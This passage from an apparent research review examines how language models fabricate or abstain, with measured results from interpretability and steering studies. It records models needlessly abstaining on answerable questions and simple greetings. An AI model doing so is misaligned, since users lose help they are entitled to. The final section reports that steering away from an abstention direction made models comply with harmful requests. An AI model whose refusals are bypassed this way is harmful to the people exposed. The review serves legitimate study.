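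The signal has some influence on what a model writes. When Cho and colleagues shifted Qwen2-7B's hidden states along the probe's direction, the error rate ranged from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other. Shifting them along random directions changed it by less than a percentage point.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for fragility instead. They suggest that a fact learned from many contexts has broad support in the network's weights, while a memorised mistake has narrow support and is easier to disturb. Their method works as follows:

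1. The model answers a question, and a separate program picks out the key name in the answer.
2. The researchers compute a gradient, g, which describes how small changes to the weights of the last layer would affect the model's prediction of that name.
3. They add random noise to the numbers that represent the question and compute a second gradient, g′.
4. The score is ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)), which is high when the gradient is large and the noise changes its direction.

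Liew and colleagues isolated what they call stubborn errors by drawing five answers per question at temperature 1 and keeping the questions with highly consistent answers. Across two Llama models and three sets of questions, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. The gradient score's AUROC was higher by 0.01 to 0.19.

If every draw had agreed, the discrete version of semantic entropy would have scored 0.5 on those draws. It reached 0.76 in one case, so either some draws disagreed or the researchers computed it from other draws. The gradient score may also partly reflect the model's confidence, because gradients shrink as a token's probability approaches 1. Liew and colleagues warn that the method could flag rare facts that the model gets right.

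These results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' margins because the margins measure something different, namely how strongly each layer favours one token over the next. Cho and colleagues' probe reads the hidden state after a complete answer, and the gradient method also needs an answer, so neither can give a warning before the model writes. The correctness probes that Phillips and colleagues trained at the end of the prompt come closer to giving an early warning, since they gave different scores to many questions on which all the samples agreed.

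### Inviting the model to abstain

Huang and colleagues also tried to turn confident errors into abstentions. They told four tuned models to answer "I do not know" unless completely confident, and tested each model on equal numbers of questions it had confidently answered correctly and incorrectly.

| Model | Confident errors removed | Confident right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 1.3% |
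| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.8% | 34.8% |

The effect in the first two rows is smaller than it looks, because 3.2% and 3.7% of their errors disappeared even in a control run without the instruction.

Qwen3-8B's result is the most informative. The instruction inviting it to abstain removed three quarters of its confident errors, nearly all through abstention, but also a third of its confident right answers. That single change of wording would have an AUROC of about 0.70 as an error detector. A vote among five draws removed only 1.5% of the errors, so the model's answers were stable across draws, even though the invitation to abstain separated right from wrong answers to some extent.

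When asked to review its answer and allowed to reply "I do not know", Tülu 3 abstained on 99% of the wrong answers but also lost 98% of the right ones. Its abstentions therefore gave almost no information about which answers were wrong.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long reply, a model may repeat or extend a fabrication because it is continuing text that already contains one. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how often this happens in Qwen3 models' replies, using Claude with web search to check each claim.

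In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still more accurate overall. The chance that a claim was unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one after a supported claim, and from about 80% to about 50% after an unsupported claim.

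Neighbouring claims often concern the same detail, so a model that doesn't know that detail could make several errors in a row without one causing the next. Chakrabarti found the same pattern when looking only at replies that mixed supported and unsupported claims. This helps to rule out differences between topics as the explanation, but not differences between parts of a topic.

An intervention gives better evidence of cause. For each candidate token, Chakrabarti defines δ as the log-probability from the model minus the log-probability from a stronger model. The average squared disagreement then splits into two parts:

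E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

The intervention reduced the variance without changing the mean. It cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% in six models from three families. But it used the stronger model's probabilities at every adjusted step, so it may have supplied some of the missing knowledge. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit on what such a correction could achieve, not a method ready for use.

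Chakrabarti also argues that semantic entropy can't detect the variance term because it uses only the model's own probabilities. This prevents it from computing the variance exactly, but the two could still be correlated. In four Qwen3 models, average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first one in a run. There were also nearly four times as many follow-on claims as first claims (10,900 compared with 2,858).

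The figures show that a fixed threshold would catch fewer follow-on fabrications, but they cover only unsupported claims. If semantic entropy also falls for supported claims later in a reply, it could still separate supported from unsupported claims there as well as it does earlier.

How often a fabrication recurs also depends on where the redraw begins. Suppose that answers A to J in the invented case are birthplaces, and that after each one the model names a particular local school with probability 0.9. Two replies drawn from the original prompt would name the same school only about 4% of the time. Two continuations of a reply that already gives birthplace D would name the same school at least 81% of the time. The birthplace would look arbitrary and the school well established, although the model has no more basis for the school than for the birthplace.

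Farquhar and colleagues' method for biographies is vulnerable to this problem because its new questions to the model include the text before a claim.

### Changing the prompt instead of redrawing

A model can also give the same answer on every draw but a different one when the question is rearranged. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) call this *prompt multiplicity*, meaning that different versions of a prompt give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They tested 16 models on multiple-choice benchmarks and, depending on the benchmark, shuffled the answer options, shuffled the solved examples or paraphrased the text.

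Their main measure, *ambiguity*, is the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different choices. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, ambiguity was between 50% and 61% for five of the six models in their main results and 31% for the sixth, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Average accuracy varied little across prompts, with a standard deviation of at most 0.62 percentage points.

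One question concerns a pregnant woman whose doctors are testing for Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the options changed order. The tuned version always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

The program picked the option to which the model assigned the highest length-adjusted probability, so these changes did not come from sampling. Rerunning an identical prompt would give the same choice, apart from rounding differences. A model could therefore score 50% on ambiguity without ever changing its answer to a fixed prompt.

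Conversely, the ten wrong answers in the invented case would vary from draw to draw even if every version of the prompt produced exactly the same probabilities. Redrawing measures how widely one distribution spreads, so rewording the prompt is needed to test whether the distribution itself depends on details that shouldn't matter.

Ambiguity also rises with the number of prompts tried, because a single changed answer makes a question ambiguous. If each of ten prompts had an independent 5% chance of changing the model's usual answer, about 40% of questions would count as ambiguous. Ganesh and colleagues also use a stricter measure, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts agree, and call an answer consistent when this is at least 0.8. By that standard, most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, while many more answers on Med-HALT depended on the prompt.

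They then tested four uncertainty-based detectors on three benchmarks and concluded that such methods detect consistency rather than correctness. Average scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 tests, but between right and wrong answers in only six, none of them on TruthfulQA. The detectors therefore picked up some errors on the other two benchmarks, but not on TruthfulQA, where the models mostly repeated the same misconception.

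## The default "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small commercial model, in October 2024. When asked for a one-word answer to which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model starts its reply with "Basketball" with a probability of 99.9%. When the question names an invented person, Michael Batkin, the first token is "I" with a probability of 99.7%, and the model apologises for not finding a record of him. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how the network produces these different openings.

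### Features and attribution graphs

A single artificial neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network to represent the activity of many neurons with a larger set of *features*. Only a few features are active at any token, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or an apology. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. The Haiku study used 30 million features.

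Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to connect features into an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one output token. Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely output tokens. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active *s* is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. Positive arrows promote the target and negative ones suppress it. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if that total passes a threshold. In a made-up example, a feature that gets +6 from the chat format and −5 from a familiar name has a total input of 1, so it could still be weakly active.

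A full graph can have millions of arrows. A program removes the least influential parts, which leaves about a tenth of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand. The resulting graph is a hypothesis, which they test by raising or lowering the activation of a group of features in the original model.

### Abstaining by default

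Without the chat format, Haiku continues the text, and it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the "I" of "I apologize". Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant help activate this group, so Lindsey and colleagues infer that the "can't answer" features are active by default. "Unknown name" features also help activate them. A generic feature for first names activates the "unknown name" features, so the network also treats names as unfamiliar by default.

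In the Jordan prompt, features for Jordan activate a group of "known answer" features, and both sets of features suppress the "can't answer" group. The "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups were at most 10% as active in the Jordan prompt as in the Batkin prompt. The "known answer" group can be partly active, and it reached 28% of its Jordan level even for Batkin.

The table shows how changing each group of features affected the first token. Strengths are multiples of the features' ordinary activation, and a minus sign means the activation was pushed below zero.

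| Name in the question | Change | Most likely first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I" 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" −10× | Chess 39%, Tennis 11.5%, Hockey 7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" +5× | Chess 51%, Tennis 14%, Hockey 9%, "I" 9%, Cricket 5% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" −20× | Chess 88%, "I" 1% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" +20× | "I" 54%, Basketball 34%, None 11% |
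| Jordan | "Known answer" −20× | Start of "Hypothetical", "Underspecified" or similar 91%, No 5% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" +20× | Basketball 99% |

All three changes to the Batkin prompt turned an abstention into a fabrication. On the Jordan prompt, raising "can't answer" made an abstention the most likely opening, but suppressing "known answer" mostly produced odd one-word replies instead of the usual apology. Raising "unknown name" didn't cause an abstention at any strength that left the model working.

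### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The section on entity recognition covers only a few prompts. One reason is the labour involved. A person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

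The graphs also describe not Haiku itself but a *replacement model*, in which features replace the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of tests, which excluded easily predicted tokens. For a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the two outputs match exactly. But two networks can compute the same output in different ways, and nobody can interpret the correction terms.

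Another gap is in attention, the part of the network that moves information between token positions. The method takes the attention pattern as given, so a graph can show what information moved but not why. If recognising a name changes how much later steps attend to it, the graph won't show that effect.

The interventions avoid some of these problems because they act on Haiku itself, but they needed strengths far above the features' natural levels. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

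### A familiar name and the wrong paper

The researchers also asked Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. It abstained, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. When they raised those features to 5×, Haiku wrote that Batson was a researcher with several papers but still declined to name one. At 15×, it called him an American author and invented a work called "The Batson Principle".

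In the reply at 5×, the model still abstained after a few words, even though both the "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups had already fallen to 10% or less. Something else must have caused that abstention, perhaps other features or the same ones becoming active later in the reply.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active and were suppressing the "can't answer" features. Pushing the "known answer" features down to −10× made the model apologise and decline to answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Karpathy's name activated these features even though the model didn't know the answer.

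A longer reply to the same question, also printed in the paper, complicates this explanation. After giving the wrong title, Haiku credits that work mainly to Alex Krizhevsky and then names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. Haiku therefore had some information about his papers, which makes this a weaker example than it first appears of a model recognizing a name but knowing nothing more. It may have named the more famous title first because that title fits almost any deep learning researcher.

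### Related features in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in Google's open Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on only one of these groups across all four types. One feature responds to "20 Angry Men" but not to the real film "12 Angry Men".

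Amplifying this unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model abstain on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced abstention. Amplifying the known-entity feature reduced abstention only slightly overall, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism, because they had found the features in the base model. They saw similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

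They also found that amplifying the unknown-entity feature made some attention heads attend less to the position of an entity's name, from which those heads fetch facts about the entity. So the feature may partly prevent recall as well as promote abstention. Attribution graphs that hold attention fixed would not show this effect.

The steering used a push about twice the size of the hidden state itself, so it is unclear whether the feature has the same role at its ordinary strength. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this by copying the feature's natural value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one. They measured

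ρ = (change in abstention after copying) / (natural difference in abstention between the two questions)

Che and Li confirmed that the large push has a strong effect, but copying the feature's natural values reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. Their test could detect an effect at natural values, because it found one for a separately fitted refusal direction.

This weakens the claim that Gemma normally relies on that single feature to abstain. It doesn't rule out a mechanism spread over many features, and Lindsey and colleagues changed whole groups of features in Haiku. But because they used interventions of 5× to 20×, it is similarly unclear whether Haiku normally relies on those groups to abstain, and nobody has reported the equivalent test on it.

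A multilingual steering test on the base version of Gemma 2 2B shows how narrow the useful range of steering strengths can be. The test amplified 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin. At twice their normal activation, the probability the model gave to basketball as Batkin's sport rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. At five times, it fell to 1.6%. In Arabic, the same approach worked at normal activation but failed at twice that level. Many of these features may represent basketball or Jordan himself, so the test doesn't isolate name recognition.

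The Arabic results also show that recognizing an entity does not guarantee a correct answer. The model's top prediction for the location of the Eiffel Tower was Dubai, and transferring the Eiffel Tower's features to an invented tower raised the probability of Dubai from 2.8% to 7.5%.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model's familiarity with a name can be easy to detect even when it knows little about the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish model, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. In every version, a probe could separate famous names from invented ones before the first word of the answer, with an AUROC of 0.99 or higher. But when asked five times who each of 42 famous athletes was, the four models were right every time for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of them. The grading was strict and counted some cut-off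 answers as wrong. A more lenient standard gave 6, 16, 24 and 33.

The familiarity signal did not make these models abstain either. Two thirds of the 2,520 draws about athletes concerned obscure or invented people, yet the models abstained on only two draws in the whole set. So not every chat model has a default like Haiku's.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B. A probe separated invented from real entities perfectly, but the model still fabricated answers to about 70% of questions about the invented ones. Amplifying a feature that responded to unrecognised names, even by 50 times, didn't increase abstention. This feature was different from Ferrando and colleagues' and came from a later layer.

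Recognition also produces false positives in recent models. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names. If similar features control abstention in those models, some made-up names would turn off the default "can't answer" features.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal closer to knowledge of the fact itself. In an older Gemma chat model, they kept only the questions that it answered and searched for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature was most active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model had written anything. That is well below the near-perfect scores for recognising names, which fits the idea that a network can detect an unfamiliar name much more easily than a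 missing fact about a familiar one.

Abstention can also depend on cues that have little to do with whether the model knows the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B. All 147 abstentions were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, nearly all of which mention a year. The model never abstained on 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got two thirds of them wrong.

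### Saying "I don't know" in character

Haiku can also abstain when it has the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025) reports that when Haiku's instructions said it was a preschool student and a user asked for the square root of 27, it replied "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks. When the instructions gave it no such role, or said it was a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

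The attribution graph shows features for young children and for role-playing as a child, which boost the "I don't know" response. A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" adds to the same pathway. This feature is also active for the graduate student, so it isn't enough to cause an abstention on its own. It isn't active for the square root of 25, which the preschooler answers, but activating it on that question made the preschooler more likely to abstain.

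This case study covers essentially one graph, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the result as preliminary. Still, it is a clear example of an abstention that doesn't reflect missing knowledge. It also suggests that several influences combine to determine how likely the model is to abstain, including some that concern the role and the apparent difficulty of the question.

### How partial suppression could produce both replies

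Lindsey and colleagues didn't sample the same prompt repeatedly, so the link between their circuit and mixed replies is an inference. The "can't answer" features receive positive and negative inputs that can partly cancel. If a half-familiar name only partly suppresses these features, the scores of the abstaining token and the best answering tokens could be close. Both would then have substantial probability, so repeated sampling would produce a mix of abstentions and answers.

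Two of the interventions produced distributions of this kind. Raising "known answer" to 5× in the Batkin prompt gave "I" a probability of 9% and four sports a combined 79%. If every "I" led to an abstention, about 61% of ten-draw runs would contain at least one abstention, and nearly all of those would also contain a fabricated sport. When "can't answer" was raised to 20× in the Jordan prompt, about 98% of ten-draw runs would contain both "I" and "Basketball".

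The assumption about "I" may be too generous when researchers interfere with a model. When Kazei forced Qwen3-1.7B to begin with abstaining words in replies that had been fabrications, only about a third ended as abstentions.

The unmodified prompts are far from this middle region. For Batkin, the score of "I" is about 9.2 above that of "Chess", calculated from the rounded probabilities, and the intervention moved it to about 1.7 below. Without the intervention, there is about a 97% chance that ten draws would all start with "I". Mixed replies should therefore be more common for people or topics that the model has seen a few times than for Jordan or Batkin. The study doesn't report first-token probabilities for Karpathy or Batson, who might be closer to the middle.

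The network's state before the reply is the same on every draw, so a fabrication on the second draw wouldn't mean that the "known answer" group had misfired only on that draw.

The same abstention probability, say 0.30, could also result from a half-familiar name or from a well-known fact combined with a childlike role. Researchers could test the inference by taking names ranging from obscure to famous, measuring the features before the reply and then counting abstentions over many draws. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* addresses part of this problem by measuring the gap between answering and abstaining scores in open models.

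## The margin between answering and abstaining in ten open models

The first token of a reply usually determines whether a model abstains, so the scores of the possible first tokens show how close it came to doing the opposite. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues measured this margin in ten open models and looked for the parts of each network responsible for it. They conclude that models often answer even when their networks contain signs that they should abstain, and call this a failure of control rather than knowledge.

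### The best answering token against the best abstaining token

Nguyen and colleagues divided the vocabulary in two. The 17 abstaining tokens mentioned earlier form one group, and every other token counts as the start of an answer. The researchers found the 17 by collecting the first words of abstentions on 1,000 separate unanswerable questions, which paid annotators then checked. The *commit-abstain margin*, written Δ, is

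Δ = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

Greedy decoding starts an answer if the margin is positive and an abstention if it is negative.

The division of first tokens into answering and abstaining is rough. "The" counts as an answering token although it could begin "The passage doesn't say", and "I" counts as an abstaining token although it could begin "I think it was 1998". Even so, the margin's sign matched whether the full greedy reply answered or abstained 97.6% of the time, because few replies switch between the two after the first token.

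The margin can also be split into contributions from different parts of the network. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at one position. Every head and MLP adds a vector to a running total, and the token scores come from the final total. If component *k* adds the vector c(k), then

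Δ = κ + Σ v(k), with v(k) = d · c(k)

where d is the difference between the output vectors of the two competing tokens and κ covers the few terms that come from no head or MLP. A positive v(k) favours answering. The network rescales the total before computing scores, so the sum is exact only if that scaling factor stays fixed.

### Errors in both directions

The ten models are two sizes each of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, half of them unanswerable. In KUQ, the unanswerable questions have no known answer, such as unsolved problems and future events. In SQuAD 2.0, the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer. MuSiQue's questions require several steps of reasoning, and the unanswerable ones are missing a necessary document.

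The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. AUROC ranged from 0.640 for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The models leaned towards abstaining on answerable questions about as often as they leaned towards answering unanswerable ones, so they had no overall bias towards answering. Averaging the published results gives a negative margin, meaning a lean towards abstaining, on 29% of the answerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards abstaining on 74% of the answerable MuSiQue questions and towards answering on only 1.6% of the unanswerable ones.

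Some of the 27% are not fabrications in the ordinary sense. In one of two cases the paper examines, the question asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement can, which is vague but reasonable. In the other, a passage says that many of the Labour Party's key figures lost their seats, and the question asks whose key figures returned to parliament. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's did not return, which corrects the mistake in the question. Both replies count as errors because the dataset labels the questions unanswerable and neither reply opens with an abstention.

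### From a margin to an abstention probability

Nguyen and colleagues used greedy decoding, so they didn't measure how often a model would abstain over repeated draws. The margin allows a rough estimate, which is a calculation of this reference and not a result of their paper. If only the best answering token and the best abstaining token had any appreciable probability, the softmax would give

P(abstain) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/τ))

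The paper's main example is an unanswerable KUQ question on which Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. With greedy decoding, the model always answers it. At temperature 1, the model would abstain on about 3.7% of draws, and ten draws would include at least one abstention about 32% of the time. The table applies the formula to this and three other published margins.

| Case | Margin | Abstains at 0.7 | Abstains at 1.0 | Abstains at 1.5 |
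|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour question, Ministral 3B | 1.37 | 12% | 20% | 29% |
| KUQ example, Qwen 3.5 4B | 3.25 | 1% | 3.7% | 10% |
| Multiple sclerosis question, Llama 3.2 3B | 7.94 | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| Average unsupported answer, Gemma 3 4B | 11.75 | under 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.04% |

When the eight models outside the Gemma family answered an unanswerable question, their average margins ranged from 1.5 to 3.6. At temperature 1, a margin of 1.5 corresponds to abstaining on roughly 18% of draws and a margin of 3.6 to roughly 3%, so resampling would sometimes turn such an answer into an abstention. The two Gemma models had average margins of about 11 or 12, so a typical unsupported answer from them would recur on practically every draw.

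The approximation breaks down when a model spreads its probability over many answers. In the invented case, the margin is −1.46 and the formula gives an abstention probability of 81%. The true figure is 30%, because ten answers compete with the abstention and the margin counts only one of them. An exact version is

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + (N/M) × exp(Δ/τ))

where N is the combined probability of all answering tokens divided by that of the best one, and M is the same ratio for abstaining tokens. In the invented case N is 10 and M is 1, which gives 30%. For the margin of 3.25, the estimate at temperature 1 falls to 1.9% if N is 2 and M is 1, and rises to 7.2% if the values are reversed.

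### Finding the components that matter

To find the components behind the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each promising attention head and MLP. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the component's output, so a gate at 0 switches the component off. The procedure has four steps:

1. With the model's own weights frozen, train the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
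2. From that point, continue training with an added pressure that pushes every gate open.
3. Return to the end of step 1 and continue with a pressure that pushes every gate closed instead.
4. Label a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stays open in step 3, "abstention-promoting" if its gate stays closed in step 2, and irrelevant if it simply follows the pressure.

They repeated this from ten random starting points and kept the components that had the same role in at least eight. They call these components the *Commit-Abstain Circuit*, which contains between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components. The sum of the circuit's contributions alone had the same sign as the margin on 88% of test questions.

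Training closes a component's gate when the component adds more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and the paper labels such a component "abstention-promoting". The label can apply even to a component that favours answering on both kinds of question. In the paper's worked example, the component adds about 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. A "commitment-promoting" component adds more to the margin on answerable questions, whether it favours answering or abstaining on average.

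The running total of contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the network, both when a model correctly abstained and when it wrongly answered. It then dropped sharply in the abstentions, but in the wrong answers it kept rising until about 90% and then fell too little to produce an abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that early components build up a preference for answering and later ones correct it too weakly. This fits the late rise in the probability of "Unknown" in Olmo-3-7B, described earlier.

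Commitment-promoting components also tended to come earlier in the network than abstention-promoting ones, but the difference was sometimes tiny. In Gemma 3 4B, the average positions of the two groups differed by 2% of the network's depth.

### Removing and amplifying components

Removing the commitment-promoting components lowered the models' AUROC for telling the two kinds of question apart by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components. Removing the abstention-promoting components lowered it by only 0.03.

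Oddly, removing either commitment-promoting or abstention-promoting components made the models answer more often. Removing commitment-promoting components turned abstentions into answers on 31.7% of test questions and answers into abstentions on 3.4%. For abstention-promoting components, the figures were 17.1% and 7.8%.

One explanation is that abstaining is easier to disrupt than answering. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining, so if an intervention scrambles the scores, an answering token will almost certainly score highest. Some of the changed decisions may therefore reflect general damage to the network rather than the specific role of the removed parts.

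Modest amplification worked as the labels suggest, but it exchanged one error for the other:

| Change | Abstains on answerable questions | Answers unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting components ×3 | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting components ×3 | 41.5% | 19.7% |

The average of the two error rates stayed at about 31% in all three rows. At this strength, the components changed how often the model abstained without making it better at choosing when to abstain.

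Nguyen and colleagues then amplified the components by up to 1,000 times. Amplifying the commitment-promoting ones removed nearly all the unneeded abstentions, while amplifying the abstention-promoting ones left many of the unsupported answers in place. They take this as evidence that the abstention signal is too weak to prevent an answer on its own. But in eight of the ten models, the strongest amplification of either group left the model answering almost every question, and general disruption of the model would produce the same pattern. They compared removing these components with removing random ones but describe no such comparison for amplification, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

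### A policy trained on the components

The separate contributions might be a better guide than the margin to when a model should abstain. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to use them to predict whether a question was answerable. It made the right decision on 81.4% of test questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and cut unneeded abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%.

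The table breaks the errors down by dataset, averaged over the ten models. The figures come from the published accuracy and recall.

| Dataset | Unneeded abstentions, margin to policy | Unsupported answers, margin to policy |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 24% to 7% | 35% to 8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 25% to 12% | 42% to 39% |
| MuSiQue | 47% to 19% | 12% to 26% |
| Average | 32% to 13% | 30% to 25% |

The policy is better overall at deciding whether to answer, but about four fifths of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable questions. Unsupported answers fell sharply on KUQ, barely changed on SQuAD 2.0 and more than doubled on MuSiQue.

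The choice of components mattered, since a network trained on the same number of random components was right only 69.4% of the time. The policy also beat the margin by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two datasets it hadn't trained on. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only about 0.53 in the same comparison. This is not very surprising, because the test was whether a question was answerable, and a model that abstains on every draw has zero entropy.

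The policy's advantage suggests that the network loses useful information when it adds up its components' contributions. Contributions of +8 and −8 leave the same margin as two contributions of zero, although the first pair may be typical of unanswerable questions. In the multiple sclerosis example, a single MLP contributed 8.27 to a total margin of 7.94, and the policy abstained.

A badly placed threshold can also lose information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. The gap between its YES and NO scores still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe on the hidden states reached 0.964. The gap was always on the YES side of zero, and moving the threshold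 from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

Threshold errors seem to explain much less of the result in the ten models. If the margins for answerable and unanswerable questions follow normal distributions of equal width, the published AUROCs imply that the best threshold for each model and dataset would add only about 2 percentage points of accuracy on average. One of the exceptions is Llama 3.1 8B, which abstained far too often on MuSiQue and could have gone from 62% to about 79% accuracy with the best threshold.

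### Pushing a model towards abstaining

In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction in the hidden state, whereas gating starts from individual components. They used three kinds of unanswerable prompt: passages that lacked the answer, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. For each kind, they took the average hidden state at the end of the prompts and subtracted the average for answerable ones. They then extracted the direction that the three differences had most in common.

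To test it, they added a multiple of this direction to one layer's hidden states while the model wrote. They pushed the model towards abstention on 300 answerable questions that each model had answered, and away from it on 300 unanswerable questions on which it had abstained. As a control, they added a random direction of the same strength. The table shows the share of replies in which the model abstained.

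| Model | Pushed towards | Random push, answerable | Pushed away | Random push, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 3% | 10% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 88% | 4% | 22% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 9% | 19% | 58% |

Pushing along the direction can both create and remove abstentions, and it does so far more effectively than a random push. The last column also supports the idea that abstentions are fragile, since the random push created few abstentions but removed between 20% and 42% of existing ones. Those figures are rough because each model was tested with only one random direction.

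Lim and colleagues counted full abstentions separately from partial ones, which also offer an answer. With the push towards abstention, Llama abstained fully in 97% of its replies and Gemma in 83%, but Qwen did so in only 28%. Another 60% of Qwen's replies were partial abstentions, nearly all of which rejected the question's premise.

A reply that rejects a true premise makes a false claim. One question asked who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). Under the push, Qwen replied that the answer was no one because the question had a false premise, and Gemma called it a trick question and said that neither man had children. Replies like these count as abstentions under the judge's rules, but as fabrications in this report's terms.

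The push also made the models abstain on short conversational openers that didn't ask for a fact, raising abstention rates from 8–14% to 64–90%. When a user wrote "Hey man, what's up?", Llama replied that there was no previous conversation or context. The direction may therefore represent a general tendency to withhold a reply, of which lack of knowledge is only one cause.

Lim and colleagues found that the abstention direction only partly overlapped with a safety-refusal direction derived from harmful and harmless requests. Their cosine similarity was 0.25 to 0.68, where 1 would mean identical directions. Pushing along the safety direction made the models talk about harm, while pushing along the abstention direction made them talk about missing information or false premises. But pushing away from abstention also made every model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Removing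 the overlap between the directions reduced this effect substantially in Qwen and Gemma but hardly at all in Llama.

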